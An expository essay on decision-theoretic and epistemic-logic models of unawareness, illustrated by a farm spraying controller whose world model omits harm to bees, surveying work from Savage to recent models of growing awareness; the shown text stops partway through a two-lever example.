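# Can a learned system recognise that its own model of the world leaves out some consequences?

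## What it is for a model of the world to leave out a consequence

In economics and logic, a decision maker is unaware of an event if it is not among the possibilities she considers. This differs from thinking the event unlikely. *Unawareness* (Schipper, 2014) describes it as a lack of conception rather than a lack of information. Economists, logicians and computer scientists have built formal models of unawareness since the late 1980s, mostly with human reasoners in mind. An AI system that learns a model of the world from data can have similar gaps in its model, and it is an open question how many of them it could detect by itself.

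Suppose a controller on a barley farm chooses each season between spray A and spray B, and its model includes only two outcomes, a good harvest and a bad harvest. Spray A kills bees if applied while the clover at the edge of the field is in flower. Barley sets seed without bees, so their deaths don't affect the harvest figures. They matter a great deal to a beekeeper down the road, but the controller's model cannot represent the damage to her hives.

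The vocabulary for such cases comes largely from the statistician Leonard Savage's theory of rational choice, first published in 1954. *Foundations of Statistics* (Savage 1972) defines a state as "a description of the world, leaving no relevant aspect undescribed". An event is a set of states. An act is a function that assigns a consequence to each state, and a consequence is anything that may happen to the person deciding. The sprayer example needs a wider definition, in which a consequence is any outcome of an act that matters to someone, including the beekeeper, whether or not the model represents it. The state space is the set of complete ways things could turn out that the model can tell apart.

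In *Reverse Bayesianism*, Karni and Vierø (2010) define a state by specifying the consequence that each available act would have. If the controller can choose between two sprays, and each could lead to either of two kinds of harvest, it has four states.

| | s1 | s2 | s3 | s4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spray A | good | good | bad | bad |
| Spray B | good | bad | good | bad |

The event "spray A would fail" is the set of s3 and s4, and the event "the harvest fails whichever spray is used" contains only s4. No set of these states corresponds to "spray A kills the bees", so the model cannot assign that event a probability, however the probabilities of the states are adjusted.

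Savage did consider someone who is unsure what her acts will lead to. In his example, a cook has five good eggs in a bowl and a sixth that may be rotten, and she does not know whether one rotten egg spoils a six-egg omelet. His remedy is to combine each condition of the egg with each answer to that question, which gives four states instead of two. This works well for anyone who has thought of the question, but the controller cannot do the same for bees because it has no question about them to add.

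### A missing distinction and a missing outcome

Suppose an engineer adds the bees to the model. Each harvest can now come with the bees alive or dead, which makes four consequences and, constructing the states as before, sixteen states. Each old state splits into four new ones. For example, s1, where both sprays give a good harvest, splits according to whether A kills the bees and whether B does. Splitting existing states with a new distinction is called refinement. Savage describes the same relation starting from the larger world. In a world of a dozen eggs, "The brown egg is rotten" covers 2,048 states, one for each possible combination of good and rotten among the other eleven, but in a world that consists only of the brown egg, it is a complete state.

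The model also leaves out the case where inspectors find residue from the spray in the soil and close the field before anyone can cut the barley, so there is no harvest, good or bad. Splitting the four states cannot produce this case, because in each of them both sprays lead to a harvest. The engineer has to add a third consequence, and the recipe then gives nine states, made up of the original four, unchanged, and five new ones. Adding outcomes that no existing state covered is called expansion.

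Steele and Stefánsson, in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, illustrate the two cases with a trip to the cinema. Someone has considered that tonight's film may be French or German, and a thriller or a comedy. She may then notice that the difficulty of the language matters too, so each possibility splits into finer ones. Or she may notice that the film could be a drama, a genre she had left out. She may also notice both at once.

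*The Nature of Awareness Growth* (de Canson, 2024) disputes that the difference is fundamental, arguing that all growth of awareness is refinement. On this view, the space of possibilities always included a catch-all proposition, roughly "a possibility beyond those I am entertaining", and discovering the closed field merely splits it. This may well be right as an account of how to represent human reasoners, but a machine's probabilities can be inspected directly. The controller's probabilities for a good and a bad harvest add up to one, which leaves nothing for a catch-all. A designer could add one, and expansion would then become refinement of the catch-all. As the controller stands, though, leaving out the bees does not make its probability of a good harvest wrong, while leaving out the closed field does, because good and bad harvests together get a probability of one and should get less.

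### What unawareness is easily confused with

Low probability is the easiest to distinguish from omission, because raising the cost of an unlikely consequence can change the choice. Suppose the controller's model includes a state in which spray A scorches the crop, with a probability of one in a thousand, and that A earns 10 more than B on average before counting that risk. The controller will choose A if a scorched crop costs less than 10,000, and B if it costs more. The model leaves out the death of the bees, so the choice stays the same however much their death costs.

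To tell unawareness from probability zero, one has to test both an event and its opposite, because an agent in either state ignores the event however high the stakes. Decision theorists call an event null if the decision maker is indifferent to any payoffs one attaches to it. A controller that puts probability zero on the death of the bees treats that event as null, but it will pay almost a dollar for a ticket that pays a dollar if the bees live. A controller with no representation of bees will pay nothing for a ticket on either outcome. Schipper (2013), in *Preference-Based Unawareness*, characterises unawareness behaviourally as the case where both an event and its negation are null. The unaware agent therefore lacks the distinction between the event and its opposite. Holliday (2024), in *A partial-state space model of unawareness*, builds a definition on the same symmetry. He defines being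 aware of an event as being able to apply the distinction between it and its opposite, starting from any possibility of which one is aware.

This test is hard to run on people because a ticket that pays out if bees die mentions bees, which can alert people to a consequence they had left out. Schipper's formal acts suggest a way around this. They are something like labels, such as "buy the firm", and a buyer who has not taken in the fine print sees only some of the liabilities that come with the label. An experimenter can therefore change the fine print, keep the label the same, and see whether the buyer's choice changes.

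Historical cases rarely come with such a test, and their classification can be debatable. Karni and Vierø count syphilis as a new consequence for Europeans after the discovery of the Americas, which seems safe. They treat yellow fever in Panama differently. French doctors there stood the legs of hospital beds in bowls of water to keep ants away, and the bowls bred the mosquitoes that carried the disease. Because the doctors knew about both bowls and fever, Karni and Vierø model the link between them as an event the doctors could conceive of but believed impossible, and so gave probability zero. But believing a link impossible presumably requires having considered it, and the doctors probably never had.

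Ignorance of which state holds is more ordinary. In a standard example from this literature, the owner of a firm worth $100 a share knows that a lawsuit might lower the price by $20, but does not know whether it will happen. A potential buyer has in mind an innovation that might raise the price by $20, which the owner has never thought of. The owner is ignorant about the lawsuit and unaware of the innovation. The test is whether the owner would value information about each. The owner would pay to learn how the lawsuit will go, but would not think to ask about the innovation.

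The economists Salvatore Modica and Aldo Rustichini proposed a similar idea as a definition: a person is unaware of an event if she does not know it and does not know that she does not know it. Holliday objects that this definition wrongly counts overconfident people as unaware of things they have in mind. An investor who wrongly believes he knows that a fraudulent firm is profitable meets both conditions, even though he is thinking about its profitability. He may be unaware of the kind of fraud instead.

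Inattention is harder to separate from a gap in the model, partly because economists' use of "unawareness" covers both. Schipper (2014), in *Awareness*, lists "paying attention to" among the senses of "aware" that the formal models aim to capture, and mentions search results that people never reach because they stop at the first satisfactory one. The test used here is whether a bare reminder, which carries no evidence either way, is enough to correct the omission. A farmer who has forgotten the bees needs only to hear the word. A controller that stores the hives' positions in a table its spraying routine never reads is much like the farmer, because a line of code would fix the problem. If the controller has no variable for bees anywhere, it has no stored information that a reminder could bring into use.

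The remaining case is misspecification, where none of a model's hypotheses is the true process. *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification* (Cerreia–Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues, 2025) studies decision makers in this position, for instance a policy maker who relies on several climate models and fears that none of them is correct. The alternatives she guards against are other probability distributions over the same states. So one can ask whether any assignment of probabilities to the existing states would be correct. Suppose the controller assumes that spray A fails with the same chance every year, but the pests grow resistant and the chance rises. All its hypotheses are false, yet its model could always represent every sequence of good and bad harvests. Conversely, a controller can have the harvest odds exactly right and still have no bees in its model.

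### What plays the part of a state space in a trained system

A neural network that learns to predict harvests turns each input (soil readings, weather, a camera image, the proposed spray) into an internal description, called its learned representation, and computes its predictions and choices from that. If two inputs produce the same description, later steps cannot treat them differently. Inputs that share a description therefore form a class, and these classes serve as the network's state space, although nobody wrote out a list of them. The grouping function maps each input to its class.

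Savage's account of "small worlds" has the same structure, though he was writing about people. He observed that the states of a small world are events in the grand world and divide it up without overlap. The comparison is loose in one respect. Two different inputs to a real network seldom produce exactly the same numbers inside it, so "alike" has to mean alike for what the network does next. A network can also leave out a consequence because it has no output for it. For example, a network that spreads its probability over good and bad harvests has no output for a closed field, however finely it sorts its inputs.

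A distinction can be missing from a model for two reasons. The system may never receive it, as when the farm has no sensor that registers clover. Or the camera may record the clover, but training may discard it because it doesn't improve the forecast. Some invented figures show how little discarding it affects the system's performance by its own measure.

| | Clover in flower | Clover not in flower |
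|---|---|---|
| Good harvest with spray A | 90% | 90% |
| Good harvest with spray B | 80% | 80% |
| Bees after spray A | dead | alive |
| Bees after spray B | alive | alive |

A network that puts both columns into one class predicts harvests as well as one that keeps them apart. More harvest records will not help it separate them, because the harvests do not differ between the columns. Suppose a good harvest is worth 100, a bad one nothing, and the bees 30, and the clover is in flower half the time. Always using A is then worth 75 on average, and always using B is worth 80. Using B when the clover flowers and A when it does not is worth 85. The coarse network cannot follow that last policy, because it must do the same thing in both columns. Even if someone gave it the average loss from harm to the bees, it would always use B and average 5 less.

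Consistency is no safeguard either. In Savage's theory a small world can satisfy every axiom of rational preference and still misstate the probabilities; he calls it a pseudo-microcosm. The trouble is that what passes for a consequence in the small world, such as "good harvest", is really a gamble in the grand one, worth more in some circumstances than in others. Let g and h be two of these consequences, with h the better. The probability that choices within the small world reveal for an event B is then

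Q(B) = P(B) × E(h − g | B) / E(h − g),

where P is the person's probability in the grand world and E the expected value there. Suppose that a wet spring has probability one half, and that a good harvest is worth 60 more than a bad one after a wet spring and 100 more after a dry one. The revealed probability of a wet spring is 0.5 × 60 / 80, or 0.375. Every choice is coherent, and the figure is still wrong.

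### Three grades of recognition

The weakest way for a system to recognise such an omission is to admit that something is missing, without saying what. De Canson's catch-all expresses such an admission as a proposition. People can make it too. Schipper allows that someone may know in principle that there are events of which she is unaware, though she cannot know this of a specific event. That restriction helps to rule any unawareness out of ordinary state spaces. This admission alone gives little guidance. The statistician David Cox, whom Cerreia–Vioglio and colleagues quote, complained that "it does not seem helpful just to say that all models are wrong". If the controller marks down both sprays by the same amount for unknown side effects, it still ranks A higher.

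A local warning, which reports that the model is failing in a particular situation, is more useful. The controller might report that its forecasts are wrong on fields with flowering clover, without giving a reason, and the farmer could then stop the sprayer and call an agronomist. On the barley farm, the controller would never give this warning, because its harvest forecasts are accurate. It would need a measurement that the bees affect, such as the yield of an apple orchard next door. A system can give a local warning only if the omission affects something the system records.

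A named gap is a statement of what is missing, here that spray A kills bees when the clover is in flower. Knowing this, the farmer can switch to B on those days or count the hives. A controller that can represent the statement already has the distinction, so it is no longer unaware of the event, and naming the gap has enlarged its state space. The controller does not have to pass through the weaker grades first. The beekeeper could tell the engineer, who would add the variable to a controller that had never given any warning.

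## Whether one can know of a particular event that one is unaware of it

Nobody can truthfully say "I am unaware of the possibility that spray A kills bees", because saying so requires having the possibility in mind. In 1998 the economists Eddie Dekel, Barton Lipman and Aldo Rustichini combined this observation with three equally harmless-looking ones and proved that an ordinary state space then cannot represent unawareness of anything. Many later models of unawareness were designed to avoid this result. These models are mostly about people, so suppose that the farmer who owns the sprayer has never thought about bees and her picture of the farm is as coarse as the controller's.

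### The theorem and its proof

S is the state space and E is any event. K(E) is the set of states in which the farmer knows E, and U(E) is the set in which she is unaware of E. These sets are events too, so K(U(E)) is the event that she knows she is unaware of E. ¬E is the event containing all states outside E. The empty event ∅ contains no states, so it never happens, and E ⊆ F means that F happens whenever E does. The theorem assumes that four conditions hold for every event E.

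| Condition | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Plausibility | U(E) ⊆ ¬K(E) ∩ ¬K¬K(E) | If she is unaware of E, she does not know E, and she does not know that she does not know it. |
| KU introspection | K(U(E)) = ∅ | She never knows that she is unaware of E. |
| AU introspection | U(E) ⊆ U(U(E)) | If she is unaware of E, she is also unaware of being unaware of it. |
| Necessitation | K(S) = S | She always knows that some state or other holds. |

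The proof fits on one line:

U(E) ⊆ U(U(E)) ⊆ ¬K¬K(U(E)) = ¬K(S) = ∅.

AU introspection gives U(E) ⊆ U(U(E)), and plausibility applied to U(E) gives U(U(E)) ⊆ ¬K¬K(U(E)). KU introspection makes K(U(E)) empty, so ¬K(U(E)) = S and ¬K¬K(U(E)) = ¬K(S). Necessitation gives K(S) = S, so ¬K(S) is empty, and therefore U(E) is empty too. Since E could be any event, the farmer is aware of everything.

An example with two states shows how the conditions contradict each other. In one state the bees die and in the other they live. The farmer would notice dead bees but otherwise never thinks about bees, so she is unaware of their death exactly when they live. By KU introspection, the sentence "she does not know that she is unaware of the bees' death" is true in both states. The sentence "the bees die or they live" is also true in both. In a state-space model an event is just a set of states, so the two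 sentences express the same event, S. In the state where the bees live, AU introspection and plausibility together imply that she does not know S, while necessitation implies that she does.

Weakening necessitation does not help much. Fritz and Lederman (2016), in *Standard State Space Models of Unawareness*, restate a further result from 1998, which assumes only that someone who knows anything also knows S. The first three steps of the proof show that a farmer who is unaware of something does not know S, so on the weaker assumption she knows nothing, not even that it is raining.

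### Objections to the four conditions

Necessitation applies to the set S, however it is described, so a farmer who knows that it will either rain or not rain already knows S. One objection is that people do not know all tautologies. Mathematicians, as Schipper remarks, work hard to discover new theorems. Similarly, a farmer who has never heard of varroa mites does not know that the varroa count will either rise or not rise. This objection is about sentences, so it succeeds against necessitation only if the things people know are more fine-grained than sets of states.

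Holliday's objection to plausibility is the best one, and it uses events that nobody could know. One such event is that spray A kills bees and the farmer, who has considered the question, does not know that it does. She cannot know this event, because she would then know that spray A kills bees. Her not knowing it is therefore true in every state, so it is the event S, which she knows. Plausibility then implies that she must be aware of the complicated event about spray A, whatever she has or hasn't thought about, which seems absurd. Holliday's diagnosis is that she can know S without thinking of it as her own ignorance of something, just as a child can think of the number 4 without thinking of 1,764, although 4 is 1,764 minus 1,760. Someone who thinks that what we know are sentences can still keep plausibility, since the sentence "I do not know that spray A kills bees" mentions the bees.

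Unfamiliar words pose a problem for both introspection conditions. Schipper (2022), in *Interactive Awareness of Unawareness*, imagines a German who hears an Inuit speaker say that "muruaneq" fell today. He does not realise that the word refers to a kind of soft, deep snow, but he can tell that there is something he does not grasp. He therefore appears to know, of a particular event, that he is unaware of it. On Schipper's account, he has only a statement that he cannot connect with any situation in which it would be true or false, and this seems enough to preserve both conditions. The word is still useful to him because he can ask what it means.

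Whether KU introspection holds also depends on how well the person reasons. Schipper's survey cites 2011 work by Oliver Board, Kim-Sau Chung and himself in which the condition can fail if "knowledge" may be false or people may misjudge what they know. Satoshi Fukuda dropped AU introspection in 2021 to capture something like awareness of unawareness in infinite models.

### Whether the conditions must hold in every state

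Fritz and Lederman accept the proof but deny that it rules out standard state spaces. The "real" states in a model represent situations that the modeller wants to describe. Other states may be there only to represent what someone cannot rule out. For example, to describe rational players who doubt each other's rationality, a modeller has to include states in which the players are irrational, though she does not predict that they will be. The arguments for plausibility and the two introspection conditions support these conditions only in real states, but the proof needs them to hold in all states.

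A direct argument also counts against imposing KU introspection in every state. Suppose the farmer is unaware of E. By AU introspection and plausibility, she does not know that she does not know that she is unaware of E. Modellers usually represent a person's not knowing something by including, among the states she cannot rule out, one in which it is false. Here that must be a state in which she does know that she is unaware of E. Imposing KU introspection everywhere removes all such states, and the modeller needs them to describe her.

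One of Fritz and Lederman's models has four states. On the farm, they could represent whether spray A harms anything outside the barley field and, if so, what it harms.

| State | States she cannot rule out | Cases she can distinguish in thought |
|---|---|---|
| 1: no harm | 1, 2, 3, 4 | no harm; some harm |
| 2: harm to bees | 2 | no harm; bees; earthworms or fish |
| 3: harm to earthworms | 3 | no harm; earthworms; bees or fish |
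| 4: harm to fish | 4 | no harm; fish; bees or earthworms |

Suppose state 1 is the real one, where the farmer has the concept of harm but not of its particular kinds. She is therefore unaware of the event "the spray harms bees", which contains only state 2. She does not know that she is unaware of it, because she cannot rule out state 2, where she would be aware of it. All four conditions hold in state 1. KU introspection fails in states 3 and 4, but these states only help to describe what she cannot rule out.

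A defender of the theorem can reply that this farmer has another failing besides her missing concepts. If the spray had harmed bees, she would have known. She has learned of no such harm, so she ought to rule out state 2, but she doesn't. Fritz and Lederman acknowledge that plausibility cannot hold if her knowledge sorts the states into separate cells, which is what economists usually assume about people who don't make such mistakes. On that assumption, anyone who does not know E knows that she does not know it, and plausibility then leaves nothing for her to be unaware of. So a standard state space still cannot represent a careful reasoner who satisfies plausibility and is unaware of something. This reply has some force, but Fritz and Lederman also doubt plausibility. Without that condition, a careful reasoner can be unaware of things in a standard state space, so the dispute is largely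 about whether to accept it.

Whether plausibility is right depends on what "aware" means. Fritz and Lederman distinguish attending to something, having the concepts to conceive of it, and being able to process a sentence about it. In the Sherlock Holmes story, Inspector Gregory is not attending to the fact that the dog did nothing in the night, but he understands immediately when Holmes mentions it. Someone with no concept of a computer cannot conceive of computer prices falling. Gregory might also have every concept in a very long logical formula about the dog, yet be unable to work out whether it is true. For attention, plausibility is false, because it implies that people attend to everything they know. Most people know that there are more than four stars in the universe, but few are attending to that fact at any given time.

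Fritz and Lederman also prove an impossibility result of their own, whose conditions need to hold only in a real state. Suppose that anyone who is aware of an event is aware of its opposite, and that anyone who is aware of "E and F" is aware of F. Every event E is the same set as "E and S", so a farmer who is aware of E is aware of S, and hence of its opposite, ∅. But ∅ is the same set as "∅ and F" for any event F, so she is aware of every event. Fritz and Lederman conclude that the condition on conjunctions may suit the processing of sentences but not the other two notions. For example, a person can conceive of there being both a sheep and no sheep without having the concept of a black hole. Yet "there is a sheep and there is no sheep" and "there is a black hole and there is no black hole" are the same event, ∅.

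### Three models that make room for unawareness

Ronald Fagin and Joseph Halpern published a model that allows for unawareness ten years before the theorem. They attach to each state a list of the sentences the person is aware of. In the sprayer example there are four states, one for each combination of a good or bad harvest with dead or living bees, and the farmer's list contains only sentences about the harvest. She knows a sentence explicitly if it is on her list and true in every state she cannot rule out. "The bees die or they live" is true in every state, but it is not on her list, so she does not know it explicitly. With the usual restrictions (her list contains everything she can build from her vocabulary, and she knows what is on it), plausibility and both introspection conditions hold, and necessitation fails for sentences outside her vocabulary. The drawback is that awareness of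 a sentence no longer depends only on the states in which it is true.

Schipper objects that, in this model, the farmer counts as having "implicit" knowledge of anything true in all the states she cannot rule out, including the fact that she is unaware of the bees' death. He compares this to Isaac Newton claiming to know the theory of relativity without being aware of it. He also objects that the model is an outsider's description, and that showing it to the farmer would make her aware of the bees. Neither objection matters much to an engineer who inspects a machine from outside and can see what is missing from the list, though the engineer gains this knowledge rather than the machine.

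Heifetz, Meier and Schipper (2006) replace the single state space with a lattice, an ordered family of spaces with richer and poorer vocabularies. The sprayer example needs four of them. The richest describes both the harvest and the bees and has four states. Two others, with two states each, describe only the harvest and only the bees. The poorest has a single state that describes neither. Projections are maps that erase detail, so that "good harvest, bees dead" in the richest space becomes "good harvest" in the harvest space. Whatever the true state in the richest space, the states that the farmer considers possible lie in the harvest space. The event "the bees die" and its opposite both consist of states that describe bees, so no state in the harvest space belongs to either. The farmer is therefore unaware of the event.

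In this model the chain of the proof leads back to its starting point, U(E). K(U(E)) is still a contradiction, but one in the vocabulary of bees. Its negation contains every state that describes bees and none from the harvest space. The farmer does not know that event, because everything she considers possible lies outside it. The set of states in which she does not know it is U(E).

Schipper's survey lists all four conditions among the properties of this model. Holliday objects that the lattice does not satisfy KU introspection as written, because it has a different empty event for each vocabulary and the original condition has only one. He reports the reply that the model satisfies the condition in spirit, but answers that it can do so only by giving up the ordinary logic of events. For example, E and "E and (E or F)" can now be different events, because F may add new vocabulary. In return,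 the lattice allows unawareness in people who reason as carefully as economists usually assume, and it includes the farmer's own view of her situation. Halpern and Leandro Rêgo proved in 2008 that it can express the same things about knowledge and awareness as Fagin and Halpern's model with the usual restrictions.

Holliday keeps a single space and the ordinary logic of events, but lets some states be partial. In the partial state m, the farmer has sprayed and nothing is settled about the bees. Two further states refine m. The bees die in d and live in l. If the farmer sees dead bees, she is aware of all three states, and otherwise only of m. Awareness in this model is of distinctions, and she would need to be aware of both d and l to distinguish dying bees from living ones. In l, then, she is unaware of the bees' death. She cannot know this in d or m, where it is not true, or in l, where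 she lacks the distinction, so KU introspection holds. Plausibility, however, fails. In l she is unaware of her own unawareness, yet she knows that she does not know of it, because her not knowing of it is true in every state. Holliday shows that a small exception to plausibility is enough to escape the theorem. The requirement that one not know that one does not know E is dropped when not knowing E is true in every state.

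| Model | Plausibility | KU introspection | AU introspection | Necessitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fagin and Halpern, usual restrictions | holds | holds | holds | fails for sentences outside her vocabulary |
| Heifetz, Meier and Schipper | holds | holds, with a separate contradiction for each vocabulary | holds | holds only for the union of all the spaces |
| Holliday, sprayer example | holds with an exception | holds | holds | holds |
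| Fritz and Lederman, four-state model | holds in the real state | holds in the real state | holds in the real state | holds |

Each of these models can describe the farmer's unawareness of the bees' death, but none allows her to know, in the real situation, that she is unaware of it.

### Knowing that there is something one is unaware of

KU introspection is a condition on particular events, and it does not stop the farmer from knowing that there is something she is unaware of. A family doctor who refers a patient to an oncologist typically knows this about herself. She expects the oncologist to have thought of things that would help and that she has not thought of, and she could not name one of them. Halpern and Rêgo, in *Reasoning About Knowledge of Unawareness*, capture the difference by the position of a quantifier. They extend Fagin and Halpern's logic with variables that stand for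 sentences. If Ax means that the farmer is aware of the sentence x, and K stands for explicit knowledge, there are two formulas to compare:

- K(∃x ¬Ax): she knows that there is a sentence of which she is unaware.
- ∃x K(¬Ax): there is a sentence of which she knows that she is unaware.

One can know that there is something one is unaware of without knowing of any particular thing that one is unaware of it, so K(∃x ¬Ax) can be true while ∃x K(¬Ax) is false. Halpern and Rêgo's example has an investor and a fund broker, but it also works with the farmer and the beekeeper. The farmer's list contains "the harvest will be good" and "there is something that the beekeeper is aware of and I am not". The beekeeper's list also contains "spray A kills bees" and "I am aware that spray A may kill bees, and the farmer is not". If these sentences are all true, and both women can rule out every state but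 the true one, the farmer knows that the beekeeper is aware of something she has missed, but only the beekeeper knows what it is. The variables stand only for sentences without quantifiers. Otherwise "every sentence is true" would be one of the sentences it refers to, and one would have to find out whether it is true before one could find out whether it is true.

Under the usual restrictions, the farmer in this logic can never be unsure whether she has thought of everything, though real people often are. *Reasoning About Knowledge of Unawareness Revisited* (Halpern and Rêgo, 2009) sets out to remove this consequence. It arises because the same sentences exist in every state, and the restrictions make the farmer's list the same in every state she cannot rule out. Her list is therefore complete in all of those states or incomplete in all of them, so if she is unaware of anything, she automatically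 knows that she is unaware of something.

They solve this by giving each state its own language. In one state the language contains only sentences about the harvest, and in another it also contains sentences about bees. The farmer's list is the same in both, but it is complete in the first and incomplete in the second. If she cannot rule out either state, she does not know whether her list is missing something. She knows that something is missing if she can rule out every state in which the list is complete.

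Schipper obtains the same distinction in the lattice of state spaces. He gives each state a domain of discourse, the set of events that people can refer to there, which can include events, such as "muruaneq", that the state's own vocabulary cannot describe. In his smallest example, the poorest space has two states with the same empty description, but only one has a domain of discourse that includes an event from a richer space. Someone who cannot tell the two states apart does not know whether there is anything she is unaware of. In another example she can tell them apart, and in one of the two she knows that there might be something she is unaware of. KU and AU introspection hold in both examples.

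Such knowledge can be quite detailed. Schipper gives an example in which one person can know that a second is aware of more than a third, and that the third knows something the second does not. The farmer might know this about an agronomist, who has heard of every kind of side effect, and the beekeeper, who has heard of few but knows what happened to her own hives. The farmer would then have reason to ask both, though she could not say what either would tell her.

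### Consequences for the three grades of recognition

The farmer's general admission that something is missing can count as knowledge in these models, but they don't explain how she would find out. Halpern and Rêgo write the sentence into her list, and Schipper writes the distinction into her states. In 2013, Simon Grant and John Quiggin proposed that people can infer that they are probably missing something from their own past surprises and from what they see others miss. Programming the sprayer's controller to always print "something may be missing" would not give it the farmer's knowledge, because it would print the same message if nothing were missing.

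KU introspection does not rule out a local warning, because the warning does not have to name the missing event. The controller can represent "my forecasts are wrong on the northern fields" if it already distinguishes the northern fields from the others. It needs a distinction that happens to correlate with the missing one, and the logic does not guarantee that it has such a distinction.

Someone who is unaware of a particular event can name it only afterwards, though someone else can name it at the time. The farmer can say that she was unaware of the danger to bees until this morning, and the beekeeper can say now that the farmer is unaware of it. Nobody should therefore expect a system to accurately list the events that it currently cannot represent. A system could, however, detect inattention, where it has the relevant information but does not use it. If the hives' positions are stored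 but unused, a separate routine could compare the stored variables with the ones that the spraying routine uses, and report the hives by name.

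## Acting on the suspicion that something is missing

A farmer can know that she is unaware of something and still have to choose a spray this morning. Her suspicion affects the choice only if she can put numbers on how likely each spray is to have a consequence she has not thought of, and how good or bad that consequence would be. Economists have worked out how such numbers would enter a rational decision and how an observer could infer them from someone's behaviour, but it is much less clear where she should get them.

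### A probability and a value for "none of the above"

*Awareness of Unawareness* (Karni and Vierø 2014; final version 2017) adds a single item, x, to the list of known consequences. It stands for "none of the above" and may cover one undiscovered consequence, many, or none. Two actions and two known consequences then give nine states. In four of them both actions have known consequences, and in the other five at least one action leads to x. The farm had the same nine states once the engineer added the closed field, except that here nobody has yet said what the extra outcome is.

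Their example is a patient who can take an old medicine or a new one. Each medicine either lowers her cholesterol enough or doesn't. The new one did better in tests, but it may have long-term side effects that nobody has imagined.

Karni and Vierø allow only bets that someone could settle. A promise to deliver x makes no sense if nothing new turns up, because nobody would know what to hand over. But one can keep a promise to hand over whatever turns up, if something does. So an act may pay x in the five states that contain it, and nowhere else. From seven axioms about preferences among such acts, most of them adapted from standard expected-utility theory, Karni and Vierø prove that the person chooses as if she were maximising

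V(f) = Σ π(s) u(f(s)) + Σ π(s) u\*(f(s)).

Here f(s) is what the act f yields in state s, and π(s) is the probability of that state. The first sum runs over the four fully described states and the second over the other five. The function u\* equals u on all known consequences and has one extra value, u\*(x), the utility of the unknown. This value is high for a person who finds the unknown exciting and low for one who fears it.

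Suppose, using invented figures, that success is worth 100 and failure 0. The old medicine succeeds 70% of the time and has no unimagined effects, so it is worth 70. The new one has a 5% chance of an unimagined effect, valued at u\*(x), and otherwise succeeds 80% of the time, so it is worth 0.95 × 80 + 0.05 × u\*(x) = 76 + 0.05 u\*(x). The patient should take the new medicine unless u\*(x) is below −120.

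In Karni and Vierø's model, each action has its own probability of leading to a consequence the agent can't yet describe, so suspecting that something is missing can change which action the agent chooses, even if it doesn't know what is missing.

Karni and Vierø contrast their model with Simon Grant and John Quiggin's 2015 model, in which a surprise is either better than everything known or worse than everything known. In that earlier model, people rank any act that could bring an unfavourable surprise below every act that could not, however small the chance. A patient with such preferences would hardly ever try a new medicine. In Karni and Vierø's model, a patient can weigh a small chance of something bad against a better chance of a cure, which seems closer to what sensible people do. The drawback is that a single number, u\*(x), has to cover everything from a mild rash to death.

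### What choices reveal

An observer can measure the patient's probability of a surprise by offering her a ticket that pays a prize if something not on the list turns up. If she is indifferent between this ticket and a lottery that pays the same prize 5% of the time, her probability is 5%. The observer can repeat the offer after a discovery, and Karni and Vierø allow her probability to rise or fall. Explorers who found new regions of the Earth left fewer to find, whereas the discovery of the structure of DNA raised new questions and could reasonably have made biologists feel more ignorant. To measure u\*(x), the observer can have her compare receiving whatever turns up with receiving a known prize, where she gets either one only if something not on the list turns up.

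Like a ticket on the bees, these tickets may create the suspicion they are meant to measure. Karni and Vierø therefore describe a pattern of choices that would reveal the suspicion without hinting at it. The patient can bet that the new medicine will succeed or that the old one will. The prize is the same, and the terms of both bets cover only success and failure. She prefers the bet on the new medicine but takes the old medicine. If she thought that success and failure were the only possibilities, betting on a medicine would be the same gamble as taking it, and she would take the medicine she preferred to bet on.

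This is clever, but it works only if the observer's list of consequences is also the patient's. A patient who has read that the new medicine causes nausea would make the same pair of choices, and she could say what worried her. The choices show that she has more in mind than success and failure, but one would have to ask her whether she can name the other consequence. Karni and Vierø's x can cover both cases, since they suggest also using it for people who worry that they have forgotten a consequence they know.

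A machine's choices would reveal the numbers that its designer or its training had put there. An engineer could give the sprayer's controller a probability of 5% and a u\*(x) of −200 in an afternoon. Its choices would then satisfy all seven axioms, but both numbers might still be badly wrong.

Planning ahead adds a difficulty, because a discovery can change what someone wants. *An intertemporal model of growing awareness* (Vierø, 2021) extends the model to many periods. The decision maker cannot plan completely for a future in which she will know of consequences she cannot yet describe, so she plans with her best estimate of her future utility. After a discovery she may abandon the plan, while still thinking it was right given what she knew of at the time. Vierø also has to assume that the decision maker lumps the undiscovered consequences together in a particular way, an axiom meant to stop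 "the agent's head from exploding". In an asset market, the model implies that prices fluctuate more than they would if awareness never grew.

### When evidence exposes a wrong model

Karni and Vierø's decision maker suspects that her list of consequences is incomplete. People can also be wrong about what causes what, and they may find out only by acting. In *Unintended Consequences*, Halpern, Piermont and Vierø (2026) study an agent who is unsure which causal model is true. A causal model is a set of equations, each of which determines one variable from others. The agent assigns probabilities to several such models and chooses the action that is best on average, counting what she expects to learn from it. Then she observes what happens and updates her beliefs. If none of these models could have produced the observation, it is inexplicable, and she switches to a set of fallback beliefs. She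 does not foresee this switch, and the fallback beliefs are the modeller's description of how she would react.

In their best-known example, a governor in colonial India offers a bounty for dead cobras. The snake population can be 0, 1 or 2, and each step up lowers his payoff by 2. If he offers a bounty and people hunt, his payoff also falls by 1.

| | What the governor expects | What happens |
|---|---|---|
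| No bounty | population 1, utility −2 | population 1, utility −2 |
| Bounty | population 0, utility −1 | population 2, utility −5 |

He offers the bounty because −1 is better than −2. Local people start breeding cobras for the money, many of the snakes escape, and he ends up with −5. His model gave a population of 2 zero probability, so he discovers the error at once. He revises his beliefs and withdraws the bounty.

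The example ends well only because Halpern and colleagues assume that the governor's fallback belief is the true model, in which people breed snakes. His observation shows only that bounties don't work as he thought. A real governor would have had to send someone to find out about the breeding before he could say what his model left out.

An imaginary tribe performs an elaborate ritual before every dawn because its members believe that the sun would not rise without it. They have never missed a day, and the sun rises each morning, as both their model and the true model predict, so they never receive evidence against their belief. They could get such evidence only by skipping the ritual. But they are certain that the sun would then fail to rise, so they expect to learn nothing and lose a sunrise. Halpern and colleagues call this a "steady state", in which the best action given the agent's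 beliefs produces observations that leave those beliefs unchanged.

Their remaining example adds chance, which makes a large difference. The agent chooses between two levers, left and right, each of which gives a reward of either 1 or 0. It considers two models. In one, the right lever gives a reward of 1 75% of the time and the left lever 50%. In the other, these probabilities are swapped. Both levers actually give a reward of 1 50% of the time.

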